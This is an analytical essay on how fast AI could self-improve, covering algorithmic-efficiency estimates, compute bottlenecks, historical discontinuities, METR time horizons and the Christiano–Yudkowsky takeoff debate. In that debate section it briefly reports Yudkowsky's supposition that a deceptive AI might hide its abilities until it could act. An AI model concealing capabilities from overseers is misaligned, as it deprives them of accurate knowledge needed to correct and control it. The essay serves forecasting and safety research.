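Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the gains. Before 2017 many language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. Transformers, which have largely replaced them, can compare all the words in a passage at once. The team trained small models of both kinds and removed later improvements one by one. Most of these improvements had less than a twofold effect. All the changes together, including the switch to Transformers, reduced the computation needed by a factor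 of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7.

The switch to Transformers mattered much more in larger models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. At about 10²² FLOP, the computation used by typical leading models of 2023, the switch to an early Transformer saves an extrapolated factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data, saves a further factor of 3.7, and everything else combined saves only 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of the total in orders of magnitude.

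This would explain why measured progress is so fast despite so few important inventions. Measured against an LSTM, software seems to improve every year because developers train larger Transformers, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of software progress may have improved efficiency by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to hardware. The main weakness is that the result for 2023 extrapolates by five orders of magnitude, since the LSTMs in the experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP.

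Better data also contributed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han took a public model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the computation needed 12-fold and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold. Using both reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold reduction if the two gains had multiplied. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from careful filtering, and that filtering only selects from a finite stock of web pages.

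Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers what these findings mean for an AI that improves its software on a fixed supply of chips. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, it estimates that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7 if nobody had trained with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the future resembles the past, software progress would slow once computation stopped growing. But larger computers may also make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, and researchers have had little time to explore those. An algorithm that works well only at large scale needs a lot of computation, but not an ever-growing amount, so a company that already has enough chips could get the full benefit as soon as it found the algorithm and trained a model with it.

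### Changing the scaling law

Commenters under the 2022 post objected that Noosphere89 treated the Chinchilla scaling laws as a hard limit. These laws describe one method of machine learning, and a self-improving AI might design an architecture that uses a better method.

In a scaling law, the part of a model's error that more training can remove is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the computation used. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent α of 0.093 for Transformers. Halving this part of the error therefore takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700 times as much computation. If a new design raised the exponent to 0.12, halving the error would take about 320 times as much. Halving it twice would take about 100,000 times as much instead of three million. The new design's advantage would grow from about 5-fold to 29-fold, and would keep growing as the error fell further.

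Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers was a change of this kind, so the exchange rate in Noosphere89's argument isn't fixed. If the method stays the same, though, the scaling law is less favorable than his premise assumes, because each further reduction in error takes many times the previous computation. That makes better algorithms more valuable to an AI that can't get more chips.

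### Where the 13 orders of magnitude come from

Forethought estimated in February 2025 that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude. It calculated that a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, uses 10²⁴ FLOP to learn. It then assumed that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, reasoning that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the brain would learn 100,000 times more efficiently, a difference of five orders of magnitude. Forethought estimated that better data and better learning methods than the brain's would add another 4 to 12, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

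Every step of this estimate involves a guess. The earlier section gave estimates of the brain's speed from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that range alone could make the gap anywhere from seven orders of magnitude down to two, instead of five. The 10²⁹ FLOP figure was an extrapolation, and a smaller training run would shrink the gap. Nobody has shown that a model's operations are as useful as a brain's.

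The extra 4 to 12 orders of magnitude came from work that was still unpublished. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from August 2025, breaks down a revised version:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Enough training data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
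| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning method | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low guesses multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to 14. Forethought considered 14 extremely high and suspected some double counting, so it lowered the upper end to 10. It also replaced the 5 orders of magnitude between AI and the brain with a range of 2 to 6. Adding the two ranges gives a new total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 11.

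The largest and least certain item is the shortage of data. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, but by Forethought's count it takes in one data point a second, or 10⁹ over 30 years. The Chinchilla rule calls for about 20 data points per parameter, so a brain that followed it would need two million times as many as it gets. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead estimates how much data would produce the most learning from a fixed amount of computation, and arrives at about 10,000 times what a lifetime provides. Both calculations apply a rule for Transformers to brains, which may follow a different one. Counting one data point a second also ignores most of what a person sees and hears.

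Forethought defines these gains as greater capability from the same amount of training computation. It thinks there is much less room to reach the same capability with less computation, since no software could train a human-level AI with the few operations GPT-4 needs to produce one word. It also notes that the projected gains are far larger than any on record, as even the 700-fold efficiency improvement in matching GPT-2 is less than three orders of magnitude.

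The figure of 13 is therefore little more than an informed guess. But the low end of the revised range, 6 orders of magnitude, is about as large as the whole gap between today's chips and the Landauer limit. Noosphere89's argument holds only if software has almost no room left to improve, and even a gain of two orders of magnitude would give an AI a hundred times more effective compute from the same chips and electricity.

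### Cannell's case that software is near its best

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that a sudden gain of many orders of magnitude from software is unlikely. Evolution has tried out circuits for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and has arrived at similar solutions in many separate lineages. Human researchers then found the same solutions, in the form of neural networks that learn from evidence roughly according to the rules of probability. A much better general design would have to be so unusual that both evolution and researchers missed it, and it would have to run well on chips that engineers increasingly build for neural networks. Taken further, this suggests that there is one best architecture, and that software progress will mostly end once someone finds it.

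Cannell compares AI with video games. Whenever a new generation of hardware came out, programmers needed only a few years to learn to use nearly all of its capacity. However clever they are, they won't get Unreal Engine 5, a modern graphics system, to run on an Atari console from the 1970s.

He also disputes one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell points out that it used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime, so it didn't learn more per game than a human does. Go follows a few simple rules, which a small, fast network can capture, and playing it doesn't use most of a brain's capacity. The real world is far more complex, and larger networks keep getting better at predicting it. A commenter objected that AI had also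 beaten people at Dota 2, a much more complicated video game, and asked how complex a task had to be before AI lost its advantage.

The evidence from evolution is weaker than it looks because neural networks are a very broad family. It includes both LSTMs and Transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to differ in efficiency by a factor of several hundred. Their finding that changes to the Transformer since 2017 have barely affected how it scales is better evidence for Cannell, but it covers only a few years of human research and leaves out improvements in training data. Cannell's account of AlphaZero also implies that AI has room to improve. If people learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do, the brain must use better methods, and AI could adopt them.

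Another commenter asked why Einstein was so much more productive than the average person without using any more computation. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates such differences, because science rewards whoever makes a discovery first, and that human ability seems to level off at the top. Human brains may level off, but that doesn't show that other designs would do so at the same point.

Cannell says in a footnote that he has found room in software for "perhaps a few OOM improvement here or there" (orders of magnitude), but he thinks AI will need much of it just to become powerful in the first place. A commenter who also doubted a takeoff within days still expected software to improve by one to three orders of magnitude, perhaps within 6 to 12 months, before further gains required better hardware.

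### Whether experiments would hold research back

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, drew on evidence disclosed when the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai went public. Much of the spending outside final training runs went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that the companies never released. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs. If AI systems took over the thinking but the number of chips stayed the same, experiments could become the bottleneck.

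A key question in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If they do, researchers can run many tests with little compute. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of computation. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Suppose that researchers and computation start out equally important. With a fixed amount of computation, even an unlimited number of researchers could then multiply research effort by at most

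2^(σ / (1 − σ))

This is about 5 for σ = 0.7 and about 30 for σ = 0.83. Epoch AI used 0.7, a value from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would not last. Epoch AI also admitted, as quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and computation can easily replace each other.

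Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments the size of the largest current model instead of operations. The largest models grew so quickly that one such experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though each operation became cheaper. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as if extra staff could not replace them. On this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

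The two results come from the same 27 yearly observations, so the disagreement is about which experiments researchers need. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that final runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computation suggests that the rest was closer to nine times training computation, although the two figures may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over time, the error could badly distort the second result.

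Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and computation and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to use AI systems in place of the extra staff, and the cheapest would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the chips. Companies can now also get research labour directly from chips by running AI on them. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

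*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* points out that even a low σ would not settle the question. The elasticity describes what researchers can do with their computers at one moment, but better algorithms let the same computers do more useful work later. Better algorithms help less in Whitfill and Wu's second model. They make experiments more efficient, but they also make the largest models more capable by the same factor, so a company can still run only the same number of full-sized tests.

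Ho expects shortages of computing power to slow automated research considerably. He still gives about a 15% chance that, once AI does the research, software will improve by five orders of magnitude within a single year.

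## Whether only the first improvement is a sudden jump

Noosphere89 agreed with the Intelligence Explosion school on one point: models can suddenly become able to do new tasks as they grow. But *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* argues that such a jump only opens up a new field, where further progress comes from steady work, and that one jump does not set off another.

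The post gives two examples, human language and nuclear weapons. Language appeared suddenly, but the Industrial Revolution began 69,800 years later and took another two centuries. The post has only half a sentence on nuclear weapons, which could mean either that they were another jump that merely opened a field or that they were an exception that solved a whole problem at once.

### Measuring a jump in years

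AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), a survey of past technologies, measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a quantity was 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now raises it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. A jump is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly falls outside it.

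The answer depends on how one extends the old trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) compares the power of explosives with that of the same weight of TNT. This ratio rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500. If the old trend was exponential, the ratio doubled every 500 years, so going from 2 to 4,500 took about 11 doublings, or 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. (AI Impacts' own figure, from fuller data, is about 7,000 years.) If the old trend was linear, the same increase was about three million years of progress. The choice of quantity also matters, since AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

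### What came after earlier jumps

AI Impacts collected inventions with a reputation for suddenness and found data on 38 related trends. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, including the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. The group chose trends because they were likely to contain jumps, so its counts are an upper bound on how common jumps are.

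The survey also bears on whether one jump tends to be the last:

| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one | Trends with two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 20 | 14 |
| Large | 15 | 10 |
| Robust | 16 | 4 |
| Large and robust | 12 | 2 |

The first two rows seem to count against Noosphere89's claim, and the last two seem to support it. Noisy data probably inflates the first two, because a noisy trend produces false jumps. But the last two probably undercount, because a second jump is hard to establish when there is no settled trend after the first to compare it with. The pyramid at Meidum, which followed the first pyramid, Djoser's, was also measured as a large discontinuity, but Grace did not count it as robust for this reason.

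In at least one case, one jump clearly led to another. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around 30 kelvin, 26 years ahead of that trend. Others then tried similar materials, and the next year one of them passed 90 kelvin, a further jump equal to 140 years of progress at the old rate. Nuclear weapons have a similar history. The breakthrough of 1945 left more than gradual improvements to be made, and in 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that needed a fission bomb to ignite it and was some 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

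Even without a second jump, progress often sped up. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors went on to rise by 5.7 kelvin a year. The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. Grace describes the link between jumps and changes in growth rate as a quick observation that needs checking. There are also exceptions. After a century of pyramid building, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

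Language fits Noosphere89's pattern better, but it is a poor guide to self-improvement because it did not let people redesign their own brains, and so never completed the loop that Good described. How slow the progress after language looks also depends on the timescale used. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares 500 million years of animal evolution to the history of AI research since 1955, a comparison its author admits is forced. On that scale, 69,800 years correspond to less than four days of AI research.

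### Smooth progress and sudden abilities

Some historical jumps came from steady progress in one quantity and a threshold in another. Aeroplanes got faster year by year after 1903, but none could set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic non-stop until one had a range of about 1,600 miles. If the Wright brothers' first plane had had that range, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The first plane to cross non-stop, in 1919, averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks anyone watching the trends could have predicted that rockets would bring a similar jump when they became able to cross the ocean.

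Language models set off a similar dispute. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, predicted text about as well as earlier trends suggested. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that this missed what was new about it. You can't tell from a prediction score of 0.80 (lower is better) why a model with that score is useful when one with 0.90 is mostly useless. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if small models lack them and large ones have them, such as multi-digit arithmetic. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford showed that many of these gains no longer look sudden when measured with a smoother score.

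Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number, and the score counts only answers with every digit right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole number right about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. The score for whole answers therefore stays near zero for years and then jumps, even though accuracy on single digits improves steadily.

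The smoother score is better for forecasting, but anyone who needs the whole number to be correct still sees a sudden jump. That jump doesn't support the idea that only the first improvement is sudden, because different tasks have different thresholds, and a model that improves steadily will cross one after another.

### Time horizons in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, the most widely used measure of AI progress has been the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as how long a human expert takes to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

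METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 since 2023 and every 89 since 2024. The trend steepened without any single enormous step. The horizon was 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. There had been good reasons to expect a bigger leap, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and several training runs were much larger than GPT-4's. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate but had involved no very large jumps.

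The clearest candidate for a jump is Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that it came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the horizon from about 5 hours to about 12. That is 1.26 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the long-run rate, so the model was between five and six months ahead of that trend. Against the faster trend since 2024, it was only about five weeks ahead. These estimates are very uncertain because METR had few tasks that long. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could have been two months behind the long-run trend or nearly two years ahead of it.

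None of this comes close to a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, but that standard is too demanding for a field that moves this fast. Even a moderate discontinuity requires a jump equal to ten years of progress. At one doubling every 196 days, that is a 400,000-fold increase, which would take a model from five-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a thousand working years. An overnight jump to tasks that take one working year would transform AI research, but it would not count because it equals less than five years of progress.

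Equal multiples on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration. However, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%, though the horizons were much less certain.

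The change of slope may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that the length of tasks AI can handle was growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold, and expected growth to slow again once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's benchmark overstates AI's abilities. On real work inside OpenAI and Google, the task lengths that AI could handle with 80% reliability were 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's measure.

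METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued for some abilities while judgement lagged. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. As with the ten-digit number, a score of zero is hard to interpret because a model far below the threshold gets the same score as one just under it.

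One set of data suggests a jump, though not the kind Noosphere89 had in mind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, included a graph of Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the graph and found that it fits a substantial jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone. This evidence is only suggestive, because the graph has few points and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The pattern resembles the one in Grace's survey, where a jump often came with faster growth.

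### The argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano argues that change will probably be gradual, because if someone can build an impressive machine this year, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive one last year. By the same reasoning, he expects that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up research and changed the economy. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

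Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions usually exist but denied that they must come years earlier or have a proportionate effect. The first nuclear reactor, for example, could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. He argued that some measure will always turn out to have risen smoothly, but nobody knows beforehand where on that curve the important effects will appear. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 merits a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

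Christiano replied that he was happy to predict gradual change in things people care about, such as the money AI earns or the jobs it does, and asked Yudkowsky to propose a better measure if he had one. Yudkowsky expected that such measures would not show the change, because regulators might keep useful AI off the market and a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it could act on them.

They also disagreed about human evolution. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting for technology, so it left easy improvements unused, whereas AI companies are trying to make their products useful and will take easy improvements as they find them. Yudkowsky answered that brains selected for chipping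 hand axes could also design nuclear plants, which shows that a small change in design can bring a very broad gain in ability.

The historical survey gives Christiano some support. Jumps were most common in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the others. AI Impacts also found no jump of more than ten years in computer chess or in image recognition, where the 2012 program AlexNet is famous as a breakthrough. But the ten-year standard would miss most of the jumps that matter in AI.

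Yudkowsky's best-known reply was an analogy with nuclear chain reactions. If each neutron sets off 0.999 others on average, the reaction dies out, and if it sets off 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it. This tiny difference has a huge effect on the outcome, but only after many generations. At 1.001, the reaction takes 693 generations to double. Neutrons get through that many in a very short time, but if each generation of AI took a month, doubling would take 58 years. For the analogy to support a fast takeoff, AI must either go well past the threshold, rather than just cross it, or have a very short generation time.

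### Which step would be the first

The first-step claim is hard to test partly because Noosphere89 never specified which event counts as the first step. The comments under the post suggest several candidates.

One possible source of a sudden jump is a better method, such as an architecture that gains more from each increase in computation. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was probably a change of this kind, but the advantage of Transformers grew with the size of the models, so the improvement looked gradual. There is no reason to expect researchers to find only one such method.

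Another is what AI researchers call a compute overhang, where far more computing power is available than AI systems are using well. Suppose a company runs copies of its best AI researcher on 1% of its chips and then gives them the rest. It gets a hundred times as many copies in an afternoon. Even once all the chips are busy, better software can keep creating new overhangs on the same hardware. If the copies find a way to run the same AI with a tenth of the computation, the company can run ten times as many copies again.

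A commenter mainly concerned about catastrophe proposed a milestone: the moment when AI no longer needs human researchers to improve itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a similar one as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They all forecast that it will probably arrive in 2027.

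Whether this would be a jump depends on how the human share of the work shrinks. If AI does a fraction f of the work in no time at all, and the humans' part takes as long as ever, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

Research is ten times as fast at 90% automation, a hundred times as fast at 99%, and a thousand times as fast at 99.9%. If automation passes through these stages one by one, research speeds up enormously while humans are still involved, and removing the last of them changes little. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes a similar view to Christiano. But if the last 10% consists of a single skill, such as judging which research directions are worth pursuing, AI may acquire it all at once, and research would go from ten times its old speed to having no human bottleneck.

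Even then, full automation would not settle whether progress would keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as a separate question that depends on how much each improvement helps with finding the next.

### Step size and the Landauer limit

None of this follows from Landauer's principle, which doesn't restrict how much a single invention can improve a computer or its software. The best AI chips are about six orders of magnitude short of the limit, which leaves room for several separate inventions that each make chips ten times as efficient. If hardware were close to the limit, there would be no room for a large jump in its efficiency, though a better algorithm could still produce a jump. This part of Noosphere89's argument therefore depends on the earlier premise about chips.

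Continuous improvement can also be fast. An AI whose ability grew by 1% a day would never have a day that looked like a breakthrough, but it would be 38 times as capable after a year and 1,400 times as capable after two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the speed-up at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year without any jump. Gwern made a similar point in a comment on the 2022 post, suggesting that an intelligence explosion would still deserve the name if it took a week instead of a day.

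## How quickly AI could improve below a physical ceiling

In the last step of the argument, Noosphere89 infers from a physical limit that takeoff would last years. This conclusion would not follow even if AI faced a low ceiling that no invention could raise, because a ceiling only limits how far AI can improve. How quickly AI reaches the ceiling depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and on how long each round of improvement takes.

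### When each doubling is quicker than the last

Ord begins with a growth rule that economists often use:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is a measure of AI's ability, such as effective compute, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly AI's current ability affects the speed of further progress. When r is 1, A grows at a constant percentage rate, which is exponential growth. When r is between 0 and 1, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is above 1, each doubling is quicker, and A reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to actually become infinite. Something would stop the process first, but the rule could still describe most of the growth up to that point.

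Under this rule, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the previous one. The table shows the total time if the first doubling takes a year. Today's best chips are roughly six orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit, or about 20 doublings. Forethought's first estimate for software is thirteen orders of magnitude, or about 43 doublings.

| r | Each doubling takes | Time for 20 doublings | Time for 43 doublings |
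|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long as the last | 2,470 years | 7 million years |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times | 42 years | 260 years |
| 1 | the same time | 20 years | 43 years |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 11 years | 14 years |
| 1.32 | 0.8 times | 4.9 years | 5.0 years |

In the bottom row, raising the ceiling ten-million-fold adds only about three weeks to the time needed to reach it. With no ceiling, the curve would reach infinity a few hours after passing that higher level. All the times are proportional to the length of the first doubling, so if that took a month instead of a year, the times in the bottom row would fall to about five months.

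The later doublings in that row are implausibly short. The 20th takes five days and the 43rd about 45 minutes. If no doubling can take less than a month, each one from the 13th onwards takes exactly a month, and the totals rise to 5.3 years for 20 doublings and 7.2 years for 43. The height of the ceiling then makes more difference, but reaching the higher ceiling still takes only about two years longer.

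Yudkowsky has long argued that a soft takeoff would need finely tuned returns, for the same reason that a nuclear chain reaction normally either dies out or grows. The growth rule seems to support this, because only an r of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth for ever. But AI can improve only a limited amount before it reaches the ceiling, which makes small differences in r matter less. If the first doubling takes a year, a takeoff of 20 doublings lasts between 11 and 42 years for any r between 0.9 and 1.1. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when the ceiling is higher, and it assumes that r stays the same all the way up.

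### How high the ceilings are

Forethought estimated the total room for improvement by adding up the possible gains from three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, and builds more chips. The last column below applies the example above to each total, with each doubling a fifth shorter than the one before until doublings take a month.

| What AI improves | Orders of magnitude | Doublings | Years in the example |
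|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 43 | 7.2 |
| Software and chip design | 19 | 63 | 8.9 |
| Also chip production, with energy captured on Earth | 24 | 80 | 10.3 |
| Also chip production, with all the Sun's energy | 33 | 110 | 12.8 |

With Forethought's later midpoint of 11 for software, every total would be two orders of magnitude lower. The times in the lower rows are much too short, since nobody could double the world's chip factories every month. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the software loop has the shortest delays, because each round only requires training new models, while the production loop has the longest, because it needs new factories. This supports Noosphere89's view that hardware growth would be slow. But Landauer's principle restricts the fastest loop the least, because better software needs no extra chips or electricity.

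Gwern replied to the 2022 post that limits from fundamental physics are too loose to be useful. Quantum mechanics allows a one-kilogram computer to perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, so a computer with the mass of the Earth could perform about 3 × 10⁷⁵. The best supercomputer of the time performed about 10¹⁸, 57 orders of magnitude fewer. Gwern first gave the result as 3 × 10⁶⁵, then admitted in a footnote that this was deliberately wrong by a factor of ten billion and asked whether the reader had noticed.

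Noosphere89 answered that the post was about irreversible computers, which have a much tighter limit. That is a fair reply to the figure of 57, but Gwern had also asked what an AI could do with 30 more orders of magnitude of computation that it couldn't do with 20. The same question applies to six orders of magnitude. If the limit stretched a task from seconds to hours, or the whole explosion from a day to a week, people would still have almost no time to react. Noosphere89 even expected people to accept using 300 watts to 5 kilowatts in return for one or two orders of magnitude more computation, and thought the result would be a singularity of the kind the writer Vernor Vinge described, in which the future becomes unpredictable.

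### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Whether AI research would speed up or slow down depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but the easiest discoveries come first, so later ones take more work. Economists combine the two in an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of growth:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β is positive if ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the number that can run, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting this gives the earlier growth rule with an exponent of 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ exceeds β.

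Researchers usually report the returns to research, λ/β, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. They often call this ratio r as well, although it equals the exponent in the growth rule only in special cases. The ratio and the exponent pass 1 at the same point, so returns above 1 mean that progress accelerates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a new estimate alongside several published ones, including one from a 2024 study of chess programs by Erdil and colleagues and two from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

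| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1, and Ho and Whitfill don't trust their own data. They measured research effort by counting published papers. For language models they counted papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in Transformers, which came from computer vision. They also had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate.

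As a check, they used figures for OpenAI instead. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. If computation accounts for two-thirds of research input, these figures give returns of about 0.96. This method has the opposite problem, because it ignores research outside the company. That research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

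A bigger difficulty is that the number of chips would stay fixed in an explosion driven by software alone. On Ho and Whitfill's simplest assumption, a shortage of computation slows research without stopping it, and only the third of research input that comes from labour would keep growing. The returns then fall to a third of the estimates, which puts every one below 1. If extra researchers can't replace experiments at all, progress depends on the supply of computation, however high the returns are. Whitfill and Wu therefore treat the ability to replace computation with labour as a separate condition for an explosion, and the evidence on whether it holds is inconclusive.

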